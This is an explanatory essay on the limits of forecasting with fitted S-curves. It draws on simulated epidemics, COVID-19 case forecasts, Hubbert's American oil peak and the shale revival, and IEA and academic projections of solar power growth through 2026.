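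A simulated epidemic with two groups of people shows how this can happen. Group A is 10% of the population and group B is 90%. In one simulation, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune from the start, and people in both groups become infectious one day after catching the disease. In the other, only 10% of group A and no one in group B are immune, but people in group B take ten days to become infectious. The curves of total cases agree for about 18 days and then separate sharply. Any forecast based only on case counts from those days would be the same for both simulations, even though 25% of the population can catch the disease in the first and 99% can in the second.

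New products raise the same difficulty. The first buyers are usually enthusiasts, and if the rest of the public behaves differently, early sales do not show how many people will eventually buy.

If the damping is logistic, early data contain only a little information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis which found that observations before the inflection point depend mainly on the growth rate and very little on the ceiling, and that the reverse is true afterward.

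The worked example from the first section, which starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, shows how little the ceiling affects early growth. With a ceiling of 1,000, the level after five periods is 31. Raising the ceiling tenfold increases that level by 3%, while raising the growth rate by a tenth increases it by 40%. After 20 periods the level is 999. Raising the growth rate by a tenth then increases the level by less than 0.1%, while raising the ceiling by a tenth increases it by 10%.

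An error in the estimated ceiling can also offset an error in the estimated inflection date. Early in a logistic curve, y is approximately L × exp(k(t − t₀)), where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the date of the inflection. Doubling L and moving t₀ one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged. Many combinations of L and t₀ therefore fit early data almost equally well, and only later data can narrow them down.

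### Simulated forecasts

In a simulation the true ceiling is known, so a forecast's error can be measured. Sandberg and colleagues used a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and its inflection at time 0. They took five observations, at times −5 to −1, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then used Bayesian updating to estimate the ceiling from these observations, starting with a range of values treated as equally likely and giving more weight to those that fitted better. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

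When the growth rate was unknown, estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Supplying the true growth rate removed most of the bias, giving an average of 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

The improvement is smaller than the averages suggest. The first three true values are all below 0.05, so the errors were at least as large as the quantity itself. The initial range for the ceiling ran from 0 to 2, so a forecaster who learned nothing from the data would have estimated the midpoint, 1, which is the right answer. If the standard deviations describe the scatter between runs, a single forecast was typically off by about the same amount, just under 0.2, with or without the growth rate. The test is good evidence of a downward bias, but weak evidence that knowing the growth rate makes an individual forecast accurate.

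Two other simulations tested how much of the curve a forecaster needs to see. In one, which Sandberg and colleagues cite among earlier warnings, Constance Crozier added random errors to points on an S-curve and refitted the curve as more points arrived. The fit was very poor during the exponential phase and still wrong in the steep middle, after more than 40 points. It matched the true curve only when the data began to level off.

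*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) used the same true curve and size of error as the 500-run test, but with 16 observations at random times. With observations only up to the inflection point, the fitting software found no answer. With observations up to time 2, when the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with observations up to time 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

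### Fits that expect the end too soon

Errors in fitted S-curves tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits usually place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because the inflection comes at half the ceiling. In their simulated epidemic, later forecasts gave later inflection dates until the real inflection arrived, around day 20.

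A forecaster who knew only the current level would make a similar guess, because a standard statistical assumption for a ceiling of unknown scale gives twice the current level as the best estimate. A fit to early data adds little to this guess, even though the result looks like a measurement.

Both forecasts discussed so far fit the pattern. Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States had its inflection four years after their last census, and its ceiling of 197 million was 2.1 times the 1910 population. The COVID-19 forecast of 14.12 million cases was 1.8 times the count on the day the data ended. Sandberg and colleagues also mention decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak.

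They consider an inflection date that is too early more harmful than an error in the ceiling, because people often have to decide soon how to respond to a turning point, while the exact ceiling usually matters later. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection as a lower bound, except when the limit takes hold almost as soon as growth begins, because the estimate may then be too high.

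### Modis's defence of S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis is a prominent defender of forecasting with S-curves. In a 2007 assessment, he wrote that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of them in 22 years. He considers the curves useful if the forecaster has good reason to expect logistic growth and states the error correctly. Whatever is growing should be able to multiply and be competing for a limited resource. He also accepts a good fit to a large section of the curve as an argument in itself.

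The error estimates come from a study that Modis and Alain Debecker published in 1994. They made 40,000 fits to artificial data and tabulated how the error in the ceiling depends on the noise and on how much of the curve the data cover. Modis reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that if the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the ceiling is known to within 20% with 95% confidence. He warns that forecasters who quote an error often leave out the confidence level. A stated error of 10% usually means that the result will be within 10% only about two times in three.

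This seems far more optimistic than Cook's result, but the two tests used different kinds of noise. In the rule from the 1994 study, the uncertainty is 10% of each data point, so small early values have small errors. Cook's errors were the same size at every time, which made them about seven times the true value at the earliest time and 6% of it at time 2. Sandberg and colleagues note that fixed-size errors are likely to distort an estimate of the damping more than errors proportional to the level. Case counts and sales figures may contain both kinds.

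The rule also applies when the data cover half of the *fitted* curve, which may be much less than half of the real one. Early fits tend to place the present near the midpoint, so forecasters often believe they have seen half the curve when they have not. The COVID-19 data of June 2020 covered 57% of the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted. By the rule, with 10% noise, the total should almost certainly have stayed below 17 million. On 20 July it was 14.35 million and rising by 230,000 a day, a rate at which it would pass 17 million in less than two weeks.

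Modis warns that fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the data allow, and the bias grows with the noise in the data. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, usually one that gives most weight to recent points. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He attributes this to bad luck and points out that the error was within the 20% he had allowed for.

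He expects a forecast to hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. In a market where competitors have often launched new products, another launch is a natural circumstance, but a nuclear war would not be. This condition is more specific than Pearl's warning about serious changes in conditions, and it explains why the method may work in a stable market and fail in a new epidemic. The data from early 2020 covered the introduction of lockdowns but very little of what happened when governments lifted them.

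### What helps

The most useful information comes from outside the growth data. In the epidemic model, the early growth rate and the average time people stay infectious are enough to estimate the ceiling. The initial growth rate is β − γ, so R0 is 1 plus the growth rate multiplied by the average duration of infection. If cases grow by 20% a day and people are infectious for five days on average, R0 is 2 and 80% of the population will eventually catch the disease. If they are infectious for ten days, R0 is 3 and 94% will catch it. Doctors can measure this duration in individual patients long before the epidemic slows down.

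The Brazilian city of Manaus offers a rough test because it had few effective restrictions during its first wave of COVID-19. Nguyen and colleagues estimated an R0 of about 2.3 from data for mid-March 2020, well before the wave peaked in late April. With that value, the model predicts that about 29% of the population will catch the disease after the peak. Blood tests, corrected for fading antibodies, suggested that 30% did.

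The model fits the epidemic as a whole less well. With this R0, it predicts that 57% of people catch the disease by the peak and 86% by the end, but the estimates from the blood tests were 36% and 66%. Uneven contacts could explain part of the gap at the peak, since the model with age groups and activity levels gives a herd immunity level of roughly 40% for such an R0. The measurements were also uncertain, and a date for the end of the wave had to be chosen. Still, a forecast from the mechanism gave the right order of magnitude before the peak.

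Knowing the ceiling independently also helps. Some forecasters have suggested that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this rule is useful only if the ceiling is known from another source, because a ceiling fitted to the same data may be far too low. A forecaster who knows that the curve is symmetric can predict its second half from its first, but still has to know that the midpoint has passed.

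Even a rough idea of the mechanism can expose an implausible fit. The forecast of 14.12 million cases amounted to 0.2% of the world's population. Wang and colleagues quoted an R0 of 2.28 in the same paper, which implies that, without countermeasures and with equal mixing, the number of infected people would keep rising until 56% of the population had caught the disease. Even if ten times as many people had caught it as the counts showed, a shortage of people to infect would have slowed growth by only 2% or 3%. The main limit on growth in June 2020 was therefore people's efforts to avoid infection. Forecasting the total required judging how long they would keep those efforts up, and the logistic curve contained no information about that.

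## Oil production: a correct peak and a second rise

Geologists can estimate how much oil a country has without extrapolating its production figures, so oil forecasters have independent information about the ceiling, which curve fits to COVID-19 cases lacked. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert used such estimates to predict that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production peaked in 1970 and declined for most of the next 38 years. It then rose again, passed the 1970 record in 2018 and was still setting new records in November 2026.

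### Hubbert's argument

Oil takes millions of years to form, so people are using up a fixed stock. Yearly production must therefore start at zero and eventually return to zero. On a chart of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced, which cannot exceed the stock. Someone who knows the size of the stock can therefore rule out every curve with a larger area.

Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand. By 1959 he had adopted the logistic curve for cumulative production, according to *Testing Hubbert* (Brandt, 2006). In this model, yearly production follows a symmetric bell curve that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point, when half the recoverable oil has been extracted.

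For the United States, Hubbert started from an industry geologist's estimate of 110 billion barrels on land. He raised this to 130 billion because recent production suggested the estimate was too low, then added 20 billion for offshore fields. From the total of 150 billion, he calculated a peak at about 1965. He then supposed that there were another 50 billion barrels, as much as in eight fields the size of East Texas. This extra third would delay the peak by only about five years, to 1970.

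The delay is short because half of the extra oil comes out after the peak, and production was already so high that the other half would not last long. American wells had produced about 53 billion barrels by the end of 1955, with the first half taking 80 years and the second half 16.

The logistic formula gives a similar result. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* describes both scenarios as logistic curves with a growth rate of 6%. If the curves also match the 52.5 billion barrels that Hubbert counted up to the start of 1956, the peak comes ln((U − 52.5)/52.5)/0.06 years after that date, where U is the ultimate total in billions of barrels. The table gives the resulting peak dates for his totals and two rival estimates. The lower rival estimate, from the Department of the Interior, appears in Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023), and the higher one in Resilience's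 *Our Petroleum Predicament*.

| Estimate | Total (billion barrels) | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, most likely | 150 | 1966 |
| Hubbert, high | 200 | 1973 |
| Department of the Interior, 1956 | 300 | 1982 |
| US Geological Survey, 1962 | 590 | 1995 |

Almost quadrupling the total delays the peak by less than 30 years.

### Production since 1955

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the official production figures. In the table, the 1955 figure comes from Hubbert, the 1970 figure from NS Energy (2019) and the 2008 figure from Deming. The 2018 figure comes from EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019), and those from 2025 onwards from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (October 2026).

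| Year | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 6.6 |
| 1970 | 9.6 |
| 2008 | 4.9 |
| 2018 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 13.7 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 13.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 14.3 |

Production reached a weekly record of 14.03 million barrels a day on 13 November 2026, according to Charter'97's *The U.S. Set A New Record For Daily Oil Production* (2026).

The second rise came from shale oil, which the EIA calls tight oil. This is ordinary crude in rock so dense that little of it flows into a conventional well. Companies drill down to the oil-bearing layer, then sideways along it, and pump in high-pressure fluid to crack the rock. Tight oil made up about 64% of American crude production in 2023, according to the EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?*.

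### Was Hubbert right?

Hubbert's defenders can argue that his forecast was about conventional oil, and that shale oil is a different resource with its own curve. Separate figures for the two support this. Oilfield Technology's *EIA* reports on onshore production in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. Output from older types of well, mostly vertical, fell from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2010 to 2.1 million in 2024, while tight oil output rose from 0.8 million to 8.9 million.

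The peak is also evidence against the view that Hubbert was far too pessimistic. With the 590 billion barrels the Geological Survey estimated, production could have grown for decades after 1970.

But conventional oil did not follow his curve closely after the peak. A logistic curve with a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak in 1970 falls to about 1.0 billion barrels a year by 2008, but actual production that year was 1.8 billion. Deming puts cumulative production at 239 billion barrels by 2021, of which roughly 40 billion came after 2008. The country had therefore extracted almost all of Hubbert's higher total before shale oil became important, and its wells were still producing. Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956, and deep-water fields supplied part of the difference. Hubbert also correctly expected better recovery methods to make the decline gentler without delaying the peak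 much.

Cumulative production has now passed 255 billion barrels, so the Department of the Interior's estimate of 300 billion was better than either of Hubbert's, but in the logistic model it puts the peak in 1982. Hubbert's totals gave a more accurate date because they covered only what the methods of the 1950s could extract, which was about a third of the oil underground. He may also have been lucky with the timing, because regulators kept more than half of Texas's production capacity shut between 1957 and 1968, so output in those years did not depend on geology alone.

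Deming, a geologist at the University of Oklahoma, rejects the separate-curve defence. Hubbert had written that production would pass through "one or several maxima" before returning to zero. Deming argues that if a second peak may follow the first, a single bell curve cannot show when a resource will run out.

Hubbert's own examples illustrate the problem. In Illinois, prospectors relied on rock visible at the surface, and in about five years from 1905 they found most of the oil this method could reveal. Production then declined for decades. In 1937 companies began to explore with seismographs, which detect underground structures from how vibrations travel through them, and by 1940 production had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert expected a third cycle there. His other example, Ohio, had peaked around 1896 and was still declining slowly when he wrote, but in 2019 it produced more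 oil than in any year of the 1890s.

The UK Energy Research Centre describes "multi-cycle" models, which treat production as the sum of several such curves. These can fit the American record in hindsight, but a forecaster in 1956 would have had to predict when the next curve would start and how large it would be, and the production data contained no information about either. Hubbert did list about 1,000 billion barrels in American "oil shale", but that is a different material that must be heated to yield oil.

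Hubbert's 1956 forecast could have been proved wrong, which would not be true if any failure could count as the start of a new curve. He wrote that improvements in recovery over the next 10 or 15 years were unlikely to change the date of the peak significantly, and they did not. His forecast worked well while known methods dominated, but it was a poor guide to production half a century later.

### Bell curves in other regions

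One successful forecast is weak evidence for a general law, so Brandt collected production records for 139 regions, from American states to whole continents. He fitted six shapes to each record: symmetric and asymmetric versions of a bell curve, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall. For each shape, software found the peak year, steepness and other constants that gave the smallest sum of squared errors.

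For each of the six shapes, Brandt showed a region that it fitted well. Hirsch had earlier found that straight lines fitted American production from 1945 to 2000 better than a bell curve did. He also found that peaks in Texas, Britain and Norway were sharper than Hubbert's theory predicts. *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, a critic's article in Oil & Gas Journal, counts only 8 bell curves among 51 countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

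Brandt also found little theoretical reason to expect production to follow a bell curve. One argument relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell-shaped distribution. The petroleum geologist Jean Laherrère applied this to more than 20,000 American producers "acting in random". But producers respond to the same prices, taxes and regulations, so they do not act independently. Brandt adds that the theorem concerns how often different values occur, not how a quantity changes over time.

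His test compared how well the shapes fit past production, not how well they forecast future production. Even a good fit does not necessarily mean that a resource is running out. Deming gives the example of Pennsylvania hard coal. Its production followed a nearly symmetric bell curve because demand fell, while plenty of coal remained in the ground.

### Forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert's 1956 paper also put the peak of world production at about 2000, based on a total of 1,250 billion barrels. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that world production could probably rise for another six or eight years. In 1998 Laherrère and Colin Campbell predicted a peak shortly after 2000, followed by an irreversible decline. By the 2000s, published predictions of the peak ranged from 2004 to 2047, according to Mohr and Evans in *Peak Oil*.

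World production instead grew from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018, by Deming's figures. Sandberg and colleagues plotted predicted peak years from many sources against the dates of the forecasts, and found that forecasters had repeatedly predicted imminent peaks that did not occur. Not all of these forecasts used fitted S-curves, so the bias of such fits towards an early inflection cannot explain every failure. The forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the stock of oil is finite.

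Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* (2005) raises the question of why the method worked for the United States when it usually failed elsewhere. One likely reason is that the United States had already used a much larger share of its oil. Hubbert thought it had used 35%, while the world had used only about 7% of its oil and gas. Estimates of the world total were also changing quickly. Hubbert started from an estimate that gave the Middle East 155 billion barrels, but new discoveries had already made that number far too low. He replaced it with 375 billion, which he called a rough guess at the order of magnitude.

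World oil production will still peak at some point, but falling demand could cause the peak. Deming expects nuclear energy to replace oil before oil becomes scarce.

### How scarcity pays for its own solution

The logistic equation does not include prices. If oil production falls short of demand, the price rises, and oil that was too expensive to extract becomes profitable. Companies then have a reason to drill in more difficult places and invest in new methods. If a method works, the recoverable total increases, production rises and the price comes down again. The shortage thus helps start the next period of growth. An epidemic has no such mechanism, because a shortage of people to infect does not lead to an increase in their number.

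The history of shale oil broadly fits this account. In 2007 dollars, oil cost about $30 a barrel from 2000 to 2004 and more than $140 in July 2008, around the time American production began to recover. But prices had also quadrupled after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and American production was lower in 2008 than in 1973. A high price rewards anyone who finds a way round the limit, but it does not guarantee that someone will find one soon. Policy also mattered, and Poten & Partners' *U.S. Crude Oil Production Is Barreling On* (2025) gives some of the credit to the 2015 decision to allow exports of American crude.

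Events in 2026 showed the effect of price more clearly, because depletion did not cause the shortage. OK Energy Today's *Less drilling but continued high production of oil in 2025 forecast* (2026) reports that in January the EIA expected American production to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027, because low prices gave companies little reason to drill. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026).

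The main American oil price rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) compares this with the prices companies said in a March survey that they needed to cover their costs. These were $63 and $69 in the two largest basins of the Permian, the main shale region in Texas and New Mexico. By October the EIA had raised its forecast of 2027 production to 14.3 million barrels a day, a million more than it had forecast in January.

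Actual production responded less than the forecast, and the record in November was only about 2% above the 2025 average. Rigzone's *USA Oil Output Expected to Average 14MM Bpd in 2027* (2026) quotes the EIA as saying shale producers take several months to respond to higher prices. The delay is that short when companies already know how to extract the oil. After the 1973 embargo, they still had to develop the method, and production did not begin its lasting recovery for 35 years.

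Companies can keep improving a method after the price of oil falls. EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026) reports that American production grew in 2025 because companies got more oil from each well, even though oil was $12 a barrel cheaper than in 2024.

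## Solar power: forecasts that called the slowdown too soon

High oil prices helped to pay for shale drilling, whereas solar panels spread because they became cheaper, and their growing use helped to lower the price further. For two decades official projections underestimated this growth, and many showed it levelling off almost at once. In 2026, however, the world is likely to install fewer panels than in 2025, and records from individual countries also show that solar power does not follow a simple exponential curve.

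### The learning rate

As factories make more panels, manufacturers find cheaper ways to make them. Lower prices attract more buyers, so factories expand and costs fall again. The learning rate measures the first half of this positive feedback loop. It is the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time the total produced so far doubles. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, puts it at about 23% for solar panels. After n doublings, the cost is

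C = C₀ × (1 − 0.23)^n

where C₀ is the cost at the start. A panel that cost $100 would cost $77 after one doubling, $59 after two, $46 after three and $27 after five. After ten doublings, when the total has grown about a thousandfold, it would cost $7. With a learning rate of 20% it would cost $11 at that point, and with 25%, $6.

Each doubling takes as many panels as the world has already made, so costs fall quickly only while production grows quickly. PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* reports that total capacity tripled in four years and passed 3,000 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) at the start of 2026. At that pace capacity doubles every two and a half years, and with a learning rate of 23%, costs fall by about 10% a year. If installations instead held steady at 600 GW a year, the next doubling would take five years and costs would fall by only 5% a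 year.

The second half of the loop depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If a 23% price cut doubles yearly sales, sales double whenever the total does, and growth is exponential. If buyers respond less strongly, sales still rise but the growth rate declines, and if they respond more strongly, growth is hyperbolic.

Governments increased demand for renewable power. Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity, and California required its utilities to supply a minimum share of renewable power. According to Creutzig, such policies expanded renewables much faster than anyone had expected, and some households also paid extra for green technology on their own roofs. These early purchases lowered the price for later buyers.

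### The International Energy Agency's projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Creutzig found that the IEA had projected growth in solar capacity of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but the actual average was 38%. At 38% a year, capacity grows 25-fold in ten years, while at half that rate it grows less than sixfold.

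Later editions projected roughly constant yearly additions, each starting from the latest, higher figure. A well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra plots successive editions together. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey looked at the 2017 and 2018 editions, whose main scenario kept additions near 100 GW a year for about two decades. The table compares these projections with the outcome. The yearly figures are from SolarPower Europe, an industry association, as PVTIME reports them. Those for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from the growth rates.

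| IEA projection | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capacity, 1998–2010 | 16–32% a year | 38% a year |
| Yearly additions, 2017 and 2018 editions | about 100 GW | 449 GW in 2023 |
| | | 593 GW in 2024 |
| | | 664 GW in 2025 |

Other counts for 2025 are lower. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) gives the IEA's April 2026 figure of 605 GW, which the agency later raised to 634 GW. Even the lowest count is six times the level in the 2017 and 2018 editions. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA*, a more recent IEA outlook had additions averaging about 540 GW a year through 2035, which is also less than the world installed in 2025.

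### Why the projections were flat

The main scenario in the 2017 and 2018 editions assumed that governments would renew their existing policies when they expired. In a second scenario those policies lapsed, and in a third governments added stronger ones. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies almost doubled yearly installations by 2040, and the stronger policies doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main cause of growth, and perhaps the only one.

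He found two contradictions in this. First, if policy had caused a decade of rapid growth, keeping the same policy should have kept the growth going. Second, the scenario held installations at 100 GW a year even though those installations would have made panels much cheaper. The world had about 500 GW at the end of 2018, so two decades at that pace would have multiplied the total by five and, at a learning rate of 23%, cut costs by about 45%.

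Koomey suggested that the IEA's model might contain a built-in limit on how much solar and wind power an electricity grid can take. He had no direct evidence of this, but he had helped find such limits in a model that the US government used, where they held back wind power even when the researchers assumed high carbon taxes. Such a limit would not explain why growth stopped in the first year of each projection, when solar power supplied only a small share of electricity.

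Costs were another source of error. Creutzig found that energy models had assumed too little learning in solar power and costs that were too low for its competitors. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) also concluded that most models had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. When Creutzig and his colleagues put the observed costs and a revised learning rate into one of these models, solar power's projected share of the world's electricity in 2050 was 30% if costs soon stopped falling, and up to 50% if they fell further. Earlier scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had put that share at 5% to 17%. Solar power's actual share had already passed 8% in 2025.

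Greenpeace, which supports solar power, also forecast too little growth, so hostility to solar power does not explain the errors. Its scenarios from 2007 to 2010 had growth slowing to between 24% and 32% a year, but actual growth was faster.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA has long maintained that the scenarios in its *Outlook* are not forecasts. They show what would follow from stated assumptions about policy, which governments can change after reading them. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because governments did adopt new support for solar power after each edition, and a scenario of unchanged policy leaves that out on purpose. But it does not explain why a scenario in which factories keep making panels should ignore the effect of that production on the price of panels. Creutzig notes that other researchers often used the IEA's scenarios to calibrate the IPCC's.

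The agency does publish forecasts in a separate series, *Renewables*, which draws on announced projects and market information. In the 2025 edition, it expected the world to add 4,600 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, about 80% of it solar, according to the IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*. In the latest edition, published in November 2026, it expects 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 GW a year, according to Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026).

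This forecast is nearly flat again. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the IEA's yearly figures as 634 GW in 2025, 547 GW in 2026 and 632 GW in 2030. The agency's record is a reason to doubt the later figures, but this time they reflect a real slowdown. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts similar figures of 556 GW in 2026 and 658 GW in 2030.

### The fall in 2026

China installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. That year it also stopped guaranteeing fixed prices to new solar and wind farms, which now have to sell their power on the market for much less. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF has lowered its forecast for 2026 three times and now expects China to install 243 GW, down from 383 GW in 2025.

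The problem of too much power at midday has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. A region's panels all produce most at about the same time, so each new one lowers the price that the others' power sells for. At some hours grid operators have to switch panels off. This negative feedback strengthens as solar power's share of electricity rises. In these places, the low value of electricity at noon, rather than the cost of panels, now limits solar power's growth. Batteries can ease this limit by storing power for the evening.

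SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects solar additions to fall in 2026 but argues that this is not a structural slowdown. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports the association's forecast of 612 GW for 2026, 8% less than in 2025. The association expects installations to fall by 24% in China but rise by 3% in Europe, 11% in the Americas, 18% in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region and 48% in the Middle East and Africa. Together, the countries outside China would install about 14% more than in 2025. The association has an interest in this reading, and BloombergNEF thinks that several large markets are close to saturation. However, BloombergNEF and the IEA both expect yearly additions to grow again from 2027.

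The fall in solar additions forecast for 2026 may have a precedent. The consultancy GlobalData says it would be the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), although other analysts count no fall in 2018. China abruptly cut its subsidies that year, and worldwide growth later resumed.

Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stock, yearly additions and market share as interchangeable. For example, if 612 GW of solar is added in 2026, yearly installations will fall by 8%, but total capacity will still grow by about 20%.

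### Steady growth with pulses

A drop in one year does not show whether solar power has reached a turning point. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, *Nature Energy*, 2026) offers better evidence. It examines solar power in 213 countries and onshore wind in 211, measuring each as a share of electricity generation.

In most countries, early growth is slow and erratic. The researchers used a statistical method to find the year when it becomes consistent, which they call take-off. Solar power typically reaches take-off when it supplies about 1% of a country's electricity, and 90 countries had reached it by 2023. Growth then speeds up until grid problems, local opposition and competition for land balance the forces behind it.

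On a logistic curve, growth starts to slow as soon as it reaches its peak rate. In many countries, growth instead continued at a fairly steady pace for years, with pulses that often followed a change in policy. Jakhmola and colleagues chart examples for wind or solar power in which growth in Australia and China peaked, slowed, and then became faster than before. A logistic curve fitted just after the first peak would have set the ceiling far too low.

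Their forecasting model, PROLONG, avoids estimating the ceiling directly. When the researchers fitted logistic curves to longer and longer parts of each record, the ceiling L changed greatly as data arrived, but the peak growth rate G was much more stable. G is the largest amount added in a year, measured in percentage points of electricity generation. It comes at the inflection point, where the level is L/2, so the logistic equation gives

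G = k × L/2 × (1 − 1/2) = kL/4

where k is the initial growth rate. A fit with too low a ceiling usually has too high a value of k, so the two errors partly cancel.

To connect national growth with a world total, they simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries. Growth took off at different times in different countries and followed either one S-curve or two in succession, with random variation added. They trained a machine-learning program to predict each world's k and G from the early part of its countries' records, then applied the program to real countries.

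They tested the model by giving it data only up to 2015 and asking for the share of world electricity in 2023:

| Method | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| PROLONG, median | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

For solar power, the exponential curve's forecast was more than twice the actual value, and the logistic curve's was less than a third of it. PROLONG came close, but the test somewhat overstates its accuracy because the researchers had compared several versions on past data and kept the best one for each technology.

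PROLONG's median projection for solar power is 12.3% of world electricity in 2030, 19.6% in 2040 and 20.8% in 2050. The 90% range for 2050 is wide, from 9.8% to 46.5%. The median for 2030 looks low because it implies a rise of less than one percentage point a year from 2025, when the increase in solar output that year equalled nearly 2% of the world's electricity. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that industry forecasts based on actual projects are usually more accurate for periods of less than five years.

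In a second paper, *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (*Joule*, June 2026), the same four researchers call the choice between continued acceleration and lost momentum a "false binary". Growth in a country's wind or solar power typically stops accelerating early, when that source supplies only about 3% of the country's electricity. The share then grows steadily for a long period, at a "cruising speed" of about 0.7 percentage points a year. For solar power, the speed ranges from 0.3 to 1.9 points a year across the middle half of countries.

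A country that adds 0.7 percentage points a year takes about 24 years to go from 3% to 20%. Its growth rate falls from 23% to 3.5% over that time, even though it adds the same amount every year. Neither the falling growth rate nor the end of acceleration at 3% shows that a ceiling is near.

### How a world total can accelerate while countries slow

The *Nature Energy* paper found no inflection point for solar power worldwide, although many individual countries had passed one. This is possible because countries take off at different times. Suppose that three groups of countries have sizes of 1, 2 and 4 and take off two years apart. In each group, yearly additions per unit of size are 1 in the first year, 3 in the second and 2 in every year after that.

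| Additions in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium group | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Large group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| World | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

World additions rise every year until the sixth, even though the small group peaks in the second year and the medium group in the fourth. The groups follow overlapping S-curves, with new ones rising as older ones flatten. In the seventh year no new group starts growing rapidly, and world additions fall.

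A forecaster could not have predicted this from the world total alone, but the national figures would have shown that two groups of countries had already slowed and that no group was left to start growing. The national figures also show how much the total depends on China, whose decline outweighs growth in every other region in SolarPower Europe's forecast for 2026.

### Evidence from 120 technologies

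In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) compared solar power with other technologies. He compiled 120 growth histories spanning several centuries and found that the curves were systematically asymmetric, with the second half not mirroring the first. The logistic curve is symmetric and cannot reproduce this. A more flexible formula, with an extra constant for the asymmetry, was better than the standard curves at predicting data it had not been fitted to. Nearly the same value of this constant worked across technologies.

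A forecaster can use that regularity to learn something about the later part of a curve before it happens. Wagenvoort combined it with data on solar power to forecast future output. His median forecast for 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. Solar power produced about 2.8 PWh in 2025, so the median is a 29-fold increase and the top of the range is a 168-fold increase.

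The *Nature Energy* projection is far lower. If the world generates twice as much electricity in 2050 as it does now, a 20.8% share would be about 13 PWh, the bottom of Wagenvoort's range. His median is more than twice the electricity the world generates today. Solar power could reach that level only if it also replaced much of the fuel now burned in vehicles, buildings and factories, or if cheap power led people to use far more energy.

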